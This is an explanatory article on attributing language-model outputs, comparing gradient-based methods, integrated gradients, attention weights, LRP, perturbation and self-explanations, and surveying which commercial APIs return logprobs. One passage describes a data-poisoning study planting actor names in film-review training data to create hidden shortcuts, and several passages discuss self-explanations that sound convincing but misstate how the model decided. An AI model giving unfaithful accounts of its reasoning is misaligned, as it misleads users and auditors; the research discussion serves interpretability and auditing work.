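# Explaining a language model's output through an API: attribution from model internals compared with explanations the model writes itself

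## What is being explained, and the three ways to do it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and produces, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People use such programs to sort reviews, screen documents and answer questions, and anyone who acts on the output may want to know what in the input led to it. An explanation can be a score for each part of the input, which researchers call an attribution, or a short list of the words that led to the output, which they call a rationale.

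How much someone can learn about how a model produced its output depends on how they access the model. Anyone with the necessary hardware can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it computes with, and examine the computation as it runs. Many of the strongest models are available only through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send text to the provider's computers and receive text back, but hides most of the computation in between.

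### How a language model arrives at an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, giving every possible next word a probability. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program splits the input into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. These lists then pass through many layers of arithmetic.

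The arithmetic depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, has 405 billion of them. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. The layers also compute attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a given position.

At the far end comes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that token *i* with logit *u*ᵢ gets

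p(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ).

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process to produce whole sentences.

Software usually reports these probabilities as logarithms, or logprobs. A logprob is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token. In an example from the Mindful Modeler blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a model given the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" assigns the token "No" a logprob of about −1.018, or a probability of roughly 36%.

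The gradient is the rate at which the output score changes when one of the numbers in an input embedding changes slightly. A computer calculates all these rates together in a backward pass, which works through the layers from output to input. The ordinary run is called a forward pass. Training uses the same procedure to find out how to adjust the parameters, but for explanation, people use it to examine the input and leave the parameters unchanged. The term "model internals" covers parameters, activations, attention weights and gradients.

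### One film review

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to label short film reviews as positive or negative. ChatGPT labelled the review "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education" as positive. The question is which words led to that label.

A language model labels a review by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin describe putting the text in a prompt that ends just before the verdict, then comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". Suppose, for illustration, that "positive" gets a logit of 3.2 and "negative" 0.8. Softmax over those two tokens alone gives "positive" a probability of 0.917, or a logprob of −0.087. This probability is what needs explaining, and a different review would have produced a different one.

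Even here, the quantity to explain could be the probability, the logprob, the logit, or the gap between the two logits, which is 2.4 in this case. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) uses the gap in its study of a film-review classifier. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, uses the raw logit by default, because softmax makes each label's probability depend on the other labels' logits too.

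Saying that a word "led to" an output also implies a comparison with some alternative input, such as the same review with the word deleted. Choosing a different alternative can change the word's score.

The verdict in the example is a single token, so each input token gets one score. For a longer output, the same procedure produces a score for each pair of input and output tokens. Mindful Modeler counts 48 scores for eight input tokens and six output tokens.

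### Three routes to an answer

*Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of explanation methods, formally defines the attribution for an input of N words as a list of N real numbers. Each number's sign shows whether the word pushed the model towards the output or away from it, and its size shows how strongly.

Someone who has the model's parameters can compute such a list from the internals. The most common way is to take the gradient of the chosen score with respect to each token's embedding and reduce it to one real number per token. The simplest version takes one forward and one backward pass. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that proprietary APIs expose neither gradients nor attention weights, so their users can't compute the list this way.

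Someone without access to the internals can still send the review, record the probability of "positive", then delete "rare" and record the probability for "Offers that combination of entertainment and education". If the probability falls from 0.917 to 0.886, "rare" scores 0.031. Scoring all eight words this way takes nine queries. Huang and colleagues call this occlusion. It is the simplest of the perturbation methods, which all change the input and measure the effect on the output. More complex ones remove several words at once, since the effect of deleting two words may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Poché and colleagues point out that perturbation is closely related to the gradient approach, because a gradient is the limit of a perturbation as the change to the input shrinks towards zero.

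The remaining option is to ask a model that can follow instructions to write down which words mattered. The result is called a self-explanation. When Huang and colleagues requested a score between −1 and 1 for every word, ChatGPT wrote 0.75 for "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 for "Offers" and "rare", and zero for everything else. ChatGPT generated these scores token by token, just as it generated the label, rather than measuring each word's effect. The instructions also described the two ends of the scale as negative and positive sentiment, so 0.75 may reflect how favourable a word sounds and not how much it influenced the label.

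The table puts the three results side by side. ChatGPT's scores are real; the other two columns are illustrative.

| Word | Attribution from gradients | Fall in probability when the word goes | ChatGPT's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers | 0.118 | 0.012 | 0.500 |
| that | −0.021 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| rare | 0.402 | 0.031 | 0.500 |
| combination | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| of | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
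| entertainment | 0.391 | 0.058 | 0.750 |
| and | −0.014 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| education | 0.203 | 0.044 | 0.750 |

All three methods explain a single output in terms of the input that produced it. Finding a model's circuits, the sets of components sufficient to carry out a task, is a different aim that also requires access to the model's internals.

### Faithful and plausible

The columns differ on which word comes first, and the table doesn't show which column is right. The one that looks most sensible may be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation's faithfulness must be judged separately from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

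Suppose nearly every training review beginning with "Offers" was favourable, and the model learned to rely on that word alone. An explanation naming "entertainment" and "education" would satisfy almost any reader, but it would be wrong, because deleting both words would not change the label. The correct explanation would name "Offers", although it would look like a malfunction.

Real models do learn shortcuts like this. Eshuijs and colleagues planted two actors' names in 0.3% of a training set of film reviews, one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a small, old model, to classify the reviews. It correctly labelled 84.1% of positive test reviews with their original names, but 54.3% when the "negative" actor's name replaced them. For negative reviews, substituting the "positive" actor's name cut accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. A reader asked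 to explain one of those errors would look for a misread phrase, but the substituted name was often the cause.

This can happen without anyone planting a shortcut. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on classifiers that learned to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contained an explicit rating such as "3 out of 10".

Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with the words that human annotators marked. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two contradictory sentences, one about five children playing soccer and one about ten children playing. The annotators marked "five" and "ten". Llama-3-8B, prompted for its own rationale, gave "children" and "playing", neither of which the annotators had marked. GPT-4 Turbo gave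 "children" and "ten".

That comparison grades the two lists as a person might, but it doesn't show whether "children" and "playing" really drove Llama's decision. Fayyaz and colleagues test that separately by masking the named words and checking whether the model's prediction changes. Plausibility also varies with the audience. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flaw in it.

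Human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model worked. They worry most about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

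The way an explanation is produced does not determine whether it is faithful or merely plausible. Even attributions computed from the same model can disagree. Bastings and colleagues ran four common attribution methods on one film review and one classifier. One method ranked "eastwood" the most important word in the review, two ranked it the least important, and the fourth put it in the middle. Some disagreement is to be expected from methods that define importance differently, but a developer with full access to the internals still could not have told from these results whether the classifier was reacting to the name.

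A more basic doubt about self-explanations is whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues call them "highly plausible, questionably faithful", arguing that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how it produced that answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. They warn that a convincing but wrong self-explanation leads to unsupported confidence.

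*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence in favor of self-explanations. A model had to predict what another model would do, with and without that other model's explanations. The explanations raised the predicting model's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore carry information about how a model behaves, but a gain in average predictability does not show that the words a model names are the ones that produced a particular label.

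Any explanation simplifies what it explains, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, instead of whether it is faithful.

### What the choice involves

Faithfulness is one of four things to weigh when choosing an approach. Access comes first because it can rule an approach out. For example, gradient-based methods can't be used through an API that doesn't return gradients, regardless of budget.

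The time and money an explanation takes depend on how many times the model runs. Poché and colleagues say a typical attribution takes 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which is a matter of seconds if you run the model on your own hardware. Through an API, each altered copy of the review is another request to pay for and wait for. A self-explanation can arrive in the same reply as the label, with only some extra tokens to pay for.

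Attribution software gives more control over format than self-explanation does. It always attaches a number to each word, so the next program can rely on it being there. A self-explanation is text, and the model may skip a word, change the layout or add a remark. Huang and colleagues at first had considerable trouble getting ChatGPT to format its scores consistently, and had most success when they asked for a Python list.

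## Checking what the API lets you see

The explanation methods available to a user depend on what the API returns. For the same film review, one API may return only the word "positive", another may also return the probabilities behind it, and a hosted research service may return gradients as well. Since 2025, the largest providers have mostly reduced what their APIs return.

### From bare text to downloadable weights

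At a minimum, an API returns text. With text alone, a customer can ask the model to explain its own output, or send edited copies of the review and check whether the label changes. But most edits don't change the label. In the illustrative figures for the running example, deleting "rare" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.917 to 0.886, so "positive" is still by far the more likely word. A customer who sees only text would usually conclude that "rare" had no effect.

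Logprobs make the small change visible. An API that offers them returns the logprob of each output token and of a few alternative tokens. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide to the feature for Google's customers, Dong (2025) classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. In the sample output, "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214 (a probability of about 97.9%), "Positive" −4.8219 (about 0.8%) and "Negative" −5.6293 (about 0.4%). Customers could request up to 20 alternatives for each token.

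Dong's claim that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box" goes too far. The three numbers give the model's confidence in each label, but they don't show which words in the sentence produced it. They help explain the output only when someone changes the input and compares the new numbers with the old ones.

Even a short list of logprobs is enough to recover the gap between two logits. Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, and that total cancels when you subtract one logprob from another:

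log p(*i*) − log p(*j*) = *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ.

In the running example, the logprobs are −0.087 for "positive" and −2.487 for "negative". They differ by 2.4, the same as the gap between the two logits. A user with two labels therefore loses very little by not seeing the rest of the vocabulary, as long as the API returns logprobs for both. If it leaves out "negative", the user knows only that its logprob is no higher than the lowest one shown. Full logits remove that problem because they include a score for every token.

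None of these outputs contains a gradient. To find how the score *s* for "positive" responds to the embedding *e* of "rare", a computer multiplies together the rates of change of all the layers:

∂*s*/∂*e* = (∂*s*/∂*h*_L) · (∂*h*_L/∂*h*_{L−1}) · … · (∂*h*₁/∂*e*),

where *h*₁ to *h*_L are the activations after each of the L layers. Every factor depends on that layer's parameters and on its activations for this particular review. The word "positive" is what remains after the program has picked one token from the final scores, and countless different sets of parameters would have produced the same word.

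A customer can't estimate the gradient through a text API by making a tiny change and measuring the result, because they would have to change the embedding, and the API accepts only whole tokens. For example, they can't send an input that is a thousandth of the way from "rare" to "scarce".

A provider could run the backward pass itself and return only the result, which for the film review might be eight numbers, without revealing any of the model's parameters. Sharing the weights is a bigger step, because anyone who has them can also retrain the model, change the rules the backward pass uses to divide credit among components, and keep the exact version for as long as anyone has questions about it.

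| What the user receives | Methods this adds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Self-explanation; perturbation methods that count changed answers | Both need only text in and text out |
| Text and the top few logprobs | Perturbation methods that measure changes in probability | The numbers reveal shifts too small to change the label |
| Full logits | The same measurements for any output token | No answer can drop off the list |
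| Gradients and activations | Gradient-based attribution; methods that read attention weights or swap activations between inputs | The server runs the backward pass and returns intermediate results |
| Downloadable weights | Methods that alter the model or its backward pass | The user controls the whole computation |

Each row also allows everything in the rows above it, if the model can follow instructions. GPT-2 is completely open, but it is too weak to explain its own output usefully.

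### What the largest providers return in late 2026

Whether OpenAI's API returns logprobs depends on the request's reasoning effort. Customers use this setting to control how much reasoning, the intermediate text that many current models generate before they answer, they want. The migration rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* require developers to remove the logprob settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they never return logprobs. The 3 September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for Astra.

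GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the setting. The model names are easy to confuse. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and a customer who switched to the newer model lost access to logprobs.

If a company labels its reviews with reasoning on but switches reasoning off to get logprobs, those logprobs come from a different computation than the one that produced the labels, even though the model is the same. Both runs may label a review positive but depend on different words in it.

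This restriction is older than GPT-6. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used logprobs to judge confidence in answers had to give them up when switching from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked logprobs since the first one, o1-preview.

The newest release, GPT-6.2 Astra, also seems to return no logprobs. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), gives the launch date as 17 November and says the API rejects requests with reasoning effort set to "none". That would rule out logprobs if OpenAI has kept its GPT-6 rule.

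Google promoted logprobs and then withdrew them in about a year. Dong's guide appeared in July 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Early in 2026, customers in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests that had worked until that day failed with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model." One of them found that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning logprobs.

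That last failure can't have been permanent everywhere, because in a later thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt still got logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt couldn't get them from the newer models and asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The answer on Google's forum was that 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this is working as intended. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, another customer described almost a year in which access came and went and moved between Google's two APIs.

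New customers can't fall back on the older Gemini 2.5 models in the Gemini API, because on 18 September 2026 Google (2026) limited them to people who had actively used them before. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. The forum answer covers only the 3.X models, and Google did not announce that logprobs would return with Gemini 4 Argon, so it is safer to assume they are missing until a test request shows otherwise.

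Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API send requests to Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the logprob settings as "Ignored" and the corresponding response field as "Always empty". For some other missing features, such as guaranteed output formats, Anthropic directs developers to its native API, but it gives no such alternative for logprobs.

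Before writing an explanation tool, a developer should send a test request, which takes a minute, and check that the reply contains actual numbers. An unsupported request doesn't always produce an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned one, but Claude's compatibility layer accepts the same setting, answers normally and leaves the field blank. The test has to use the same model and reasoning setting as the finished product.

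### Sampling, reasoning text and changing versions

Providers have also removed controls that make repeated queries comparable. One is temperature, a number T that divides each token's logit *u*ᵢ before softmax, making the probability of token *i* proportional to exp(*u*ᵢ/T). At T = 1 the program samples tokens according to the model's own probabilities, and as T approaches zero it picks the most likely token every time. A related setting, top_p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

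On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic returns an error for any temperature below 1 and any top_p other than 0.99. Custom values don't work on GPT-6 Astra either. Google deprecated temperature, top_p and the similar setting top_k in July 2026, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite now ignore all three. Schmalbach, a software developer, points out in a blog post that an application can lose a control it relied on while its requests to these two models remain valid.

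Temperature matters a good deal for an explanation method that can use only the text of the model's answers. At a temperature near zero, the same review almost always gets the same label, so a different label after deleting "rare" suggests that the deletion caused the change. At a temperature of 1, with the illustrative probability of 0.917, the model labels even the unedited review "negative" about one time in twelve, so a single changed label is weak evidence that the deletion had an effect.

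At a temperature of 1, you can still estimate the model's probability of answering "positive" from the share of "positive" answers over many runs. This wouldn't work at a temperature of zero, where the model would answer "positive" every time. Detecting the fall from 0.917 to 0.886 this way takes several hundred runs of each version of the review, and each run needs its own request because Claude's compatibility layer returns only one answer per request.

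A seed, which is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, would reduce some of that noise. A user could then repeat a run or compare two versions of a review under the same random choices. But Anthropic lists the seed as ignored in the compatibility layer.

The missing seed affects self-explanations differently. If a user gets the label "positive" and then sends a new request for the label and an explanation together, the model may answer "negative" and explain that instead. To have "positive" explained, the user has to include it in the new request, but then the model is explaining a label it has read rather than one it is producing.

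Reasoning complicates even the probability that needs explaining. If *r* stands for one possible passage of reasoning, then

p(positive | review) = Σᵣ p(*r* | review) · p(positive | *r*, review).

Suppose nine in ten passages lean favourable and lead to "positive" with probability 0.99, while the rest lean unfavourable and lead to it with probability 0.01. The user wants the overall probability, which is 0.892, but a logprob taken at the end of a single run would correspond to 0.99 or 0.01. Deleting "rare" might mainly change how often the reasoning leans favourable, and the final logprob would miss most of that effect. So even if OpenAI restored logprobs to its reasoning models, they would not do for those models what they did for GPT-4o.

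Customers often can't read a model's reasoning text in full. Claude's compatibility layer leaves it out, and Anthropic's native API offers a summary. According to a developer in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, the API leaves out even the summary for Claude Opus 4.7 unless the customer asks for it.

A summary of the model's reasoning may omit the words that decided the label, so it is a poor place to look for them. Having only a summary also rules out a useful test. With the raw reasoning, and an API that accepts edits to it, a researcher could delete one step, let the model continue from there and see whether the label changed. Deleting a sentence from the summary tests nothing, because the model didn't produce its answer from the summary. Raw reasoning would still need such tests, like any other self-explanation.

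A provider can also change which model answers a user's requests. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. A researcher who scored the original review before the switch and the altered copies after it would be comparing two models, and the difference between the models would look like the effect of altering a word. It's safer to score the original again with every batch of altered copies.

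### Why providers hold back, and the case for wider access

Providers have a commercial reason to return as little as possible, because detailed outputs can help a competitor copy a model. That can't be the only reason they limit outputs, since OpenAI still allows logprobs on GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is off.

Providers also leave out logprobs to keep an API simple. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked why Google's newer interface had no logprob settings. The answer on the forum was that Google had streamlined the interface by removing "candidates", the alternative answers in the older one, so that developers get the single best answer directly. Most customers, such as a company that runs a booking assistant, have no use for the second most likely token, but the change hurts the few who used logprobs for measurement.

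Auditors have a stronger claim to see a model's internals than ordinary customers do. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss failures they could find with access to the internals. An auditor with gradients can search efficiently for inputs that make the model misbehave, and one who can retrain the model can uncover abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues also argue that explanations based on queries alone are often unreliable. They propose giving auditors documents about how the developer built and tested the system, which no API would show.

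Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can have wider access without taking the weights away, which addresses the usual objection that valuable weights could be stolen. Auditors could work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, or submit code that runs on the developer's servers and returns only the results. This argument is convincing for attribution, because a list of scores for one review discloses little. It is less convincing for an auditor who needs millions of gradients or wants to retrain the model, because the developer would have to trust the people as well as the software.

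Some outside access already exists. Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), signatories that develop the most capable models should give independent evaluators free access to them, including their chains of thought (reasoning text). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes external evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. The institute also evaluated how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI runs vetting schemes for customers too, and offers its biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind, only to approved organisations. A scheme that returned gradients to approved auditors could use the same kind of vetting.

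Attribution methods can disagree even on a fully open model, so more access would not settle every dispute about an explanation. Auditors searching for hidden failures therefore have a stronger case for opening up closed models than a customer who wants to know why a model labeled one review positive.

### APIs that return the internals

The customer may not need a closed model at all. The operator of an API can choose to return activations and gradients.

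The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service based at Northeastern University, lets researchers save and change the internal values of open-weight models running on its servers. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *NNsight and NDIF*. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that marks which values to save or change. The NNsight library turns those instructions into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF's servers, which carry out the operations while the model runs and return only the values the researcher asked for. Several researchers can share one running copy of a model, each with different instructions.

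This matters most for models too large for a university department to run. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A researcher with a laptop can use a service like NDIF to run a backward pass through the whole model and get one score for each word in a review.

An ordinary commercial host of open-weight models may offer only text and logprobs, so customers still have to check what its API exposes. If the host is too restrictive, they can use the same model through another host or run it on a rented server, which customers of GPT-6 Astra cannot do.

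Choosing an open-weight model means giving up some capability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and the gap is still a matter of months. This matters little for labelling film reviews, which ChatGPT could already do in 2023. But a company whose task only the newest closed models can handle will have to make do with whatever text, and perhaps logprobs, its provider returns.

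## Computing attributions when the weights are available

Suppose a user has downloaded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and wants to score the words of the film review. The prompt asks for a one-word label and then gives the review.

The user first chooses the output token to explain, here "positive". The forward pass produces its logit, 3.2 in the running example, and the backward pass runs from that logit to the input embeddings. It stops there because looking up a token in the embedding table isn't differentiable, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*.

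Each embedding in this model holds 4,096 numbers, so the backward pass returns 4,096 rates of change for each token, including "rare". The last step reduces each token's 4,096 rates to one score. The main methods differ in how they do this, in where they take the gradient, and in whether they change the rules of the backward pass.

### Gradients at the input

Gradient saliency takes the length of each list. If *s* is the logit and *e*ᵢ the embedding of token *i*, the score is

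*a*ᵢ = ‖∂*s*/∂*e*ᵢ‖₂,

the square root of the sum of the squared rates. A word scores highly if a tiny change to its embedding would move the logit a lot. Because a length is never negative, the score can't show whether "rare" pushed the model towards "positive" or away from it.

Input times gradient keeps the sign. It multiplies each number in the embedding by its rate of change and adds up the products:

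*a*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ · ∂*s*/∂*e*ᵢ.

In a linear model this is exactly the word's contribution, a coefficient times a value. Language models are far from linear, and both methods use only the model's behaviour close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem using the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give *x* a score of zero, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Something similar could happen with a review so favourable that one more kind word makes no difference to the logit.

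Gradient methods produce noisier scores in deeper models. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) explains this noise as a result of "gradient shattering", in which the gradient changes erratically between very similar inputs.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get past the flat regions by collecting gradients along a whole path. The user picks a baseline *e*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and the software moves in a straight line from there to the real input:

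*a*ᵢ = (*e*ᵢ − *e*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*s*(*e*′ + α(*e* − *e*′))/∂*e*ᵢ dα.

Here α is the fraction of the path travelled, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 between baseline and input gives *x* the full score of 1.

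The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness:

Σᵢ *a*ᵢ = *s*(*e*) − *s*(*e*′).

Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the actual difference in output, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise comparing the two values and adding steps if they don't match. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, integrated gradients is still the most widely used method that integrates along a path.

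The weak point is the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. The points along the path aren't valid text either, which means many of the gradients measure the model's behavior on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

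### Two tokens by hand

Suppose a made-up model reads just two tokens, "rare" and "entertainment". Their embeddings are single numbers, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and the logit for "positive" is

*s* = 4*a* − *a*² + *ab* + *b* = 8 − 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

The effect of "rare" levels off as *a* grows, and the term *ab* means that each word strengthens the other. The gradients are

∂*s*/∂*a* = 4 − 2*a* + *b* = 1 and ∂*s*/∂*b* = *a* + 1 = 3.

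Input times gradient therefore gives "rare" 2 × 1 = 2 and "entertainment" 1 × 3 = 3.

For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the path runs through the points (2α, α). Along this path, the gradient for "rare" is 4 − 4α + α = 4 − 3α, which averages 2.5 and gives a score of 2 × 2.5 = 5. The gradient for "entertainment" is 2α + 1, which averages 2 and gives a score of 1 × 2 = 2. The scores add up to 7, as completeness requires, because the logit at the baseline is zero.

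A user might instead choose a baseline that replaces "rare" with a weaker word whose embedding is 1 and still sets "entertainment" to 0. The logit at this baseline is 3, so the difference that the scores must add up to is 4.

| Method | "rare" | "entertainment" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1 | 3 | – |
| Input times gradient | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 5 | 2 | 7 |
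| Integrated gradients, weaker-word baseline | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The ranking flips twice, although all the arithmetic is correct. A small change to "entertainment" would move the logit more than a small change to "rare", but setting "rare" to zero would cut the logit from 7 to 1, while setting "entertainment" to zero would cut it only to 4. The zero baseline is the better choice here for finding out what the model would have done without a word, and the other baseline is better for comparing "rare" with a milder adjective.

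In the toy model, using more steps brings the sum of the attributions closer to the correct total of 7. If we take the gradient at the end of each step, four steps give attributions of 4.25 and 2.25, which add up to 6.5. Twenty steps give 4.85 and 2.05, which add up to 6.9.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are available after the forward pass alone. At each position, an attention head compares a query vector *q* with a key vector *k*ᵢ for each token it can draw on, and mixes the tokens' value vectors *v*ᵢ accordingly:

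λᵢ = softmax(*q* · *k*ᵢ/√*d*), output = Σᵢ λᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where *d* is the length of the vectors. A user can read the weights λᵢ at the last position, just before the label, as scores for the words of the review.

An attention weight shows how much of a word's value vector goes into the weighted sum, but that vector may contain nothing that favours "positive". The weights are also the same whether the user wants to explain "positive" or "negative", because both logits come from the same forward pass. And they leave out the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. Achtibat and colleagues note that researchers have found much of a model's factual knowledge in these feed-forward layers. Attention rollout combines the weights of successive layers but still can't distinguish between labels.

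### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as an amount to share out. Starting from the output, each neuron passes its share, called relevance, back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In a linear layer, where output neuron *j* computes *z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ, the usual rule is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ · *R*ⱼ/(*z*ⱼ + ε),

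with a tiny ε to prevent division by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a neuron with a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the governing principle, conservation: in every layer, the relevances should add up to the logit.

Transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, have operations that this rule doesn't fit. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, as the main reasons simple gradient explanations are unreliable in these models. Achtibat and colleagues derived a rule for each awkward operation and called the result AttnLRP:

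- Where attention weights multiply value vectors, half of each product's relevance goes to the weight and half to the value.
- Normalisation passes relevance through unchanged. The obvious alternative, a linear approximation at the actual input, would lose about 99% of it.
- For softmax, with inputs *x*ᵢ, outputs *p*ᵢ and output relevances *R*ᵢ, input *i* receives *x*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *p*ᵢΣⱼ*R*ⱼ). Softmax gives non-zero outputs even when every input is zero, so a hidden constant absorbs some of the relevance, and the word scores need not add up exactly to the logit.

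*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that, in practice, the method amounts to input times gradient with modified rules in the backward pass.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the attribution method on LLaMa 2-7b by replacing the input tokens one at a time, first from most to least relevant and then from least to most. The score is the area between the two resulting curves of the model's confidence, so a method that ranks tokens well scores high and a random ranking scores about zero.

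| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |

These differences are large, but the team that reported them also designed the winning method. Input times gradient, the version with ordinary backward rules, performs barely better than chance.

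A drawback is that someone has to write the rules. Wu and colleagues note that models differ in how they encode position and build their feed-forward layers, so a decomposition made for one may not suit another. Gaps in the rules can go unnoticed for years. *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that earlier versions for transformers ignored positional encoding, which represents word order, and so broke conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid rewriting the rules for every architecture by applying them to the individual operations that automatic-differentiation software records during the forward pass.

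Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to LRP. They built two small networks that always give the same output, one subtracting 1 from an input before a ReLU and the other after it. LRP gave the two networks different scores, while integrated gradients gave them the same scores. LRP's result is a defect for a user who wants to know how the output depends on the words, but less clearly so for one who wants to trace a particular network's computation, because the two networks compute the output differently.

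### Explaining longer answers

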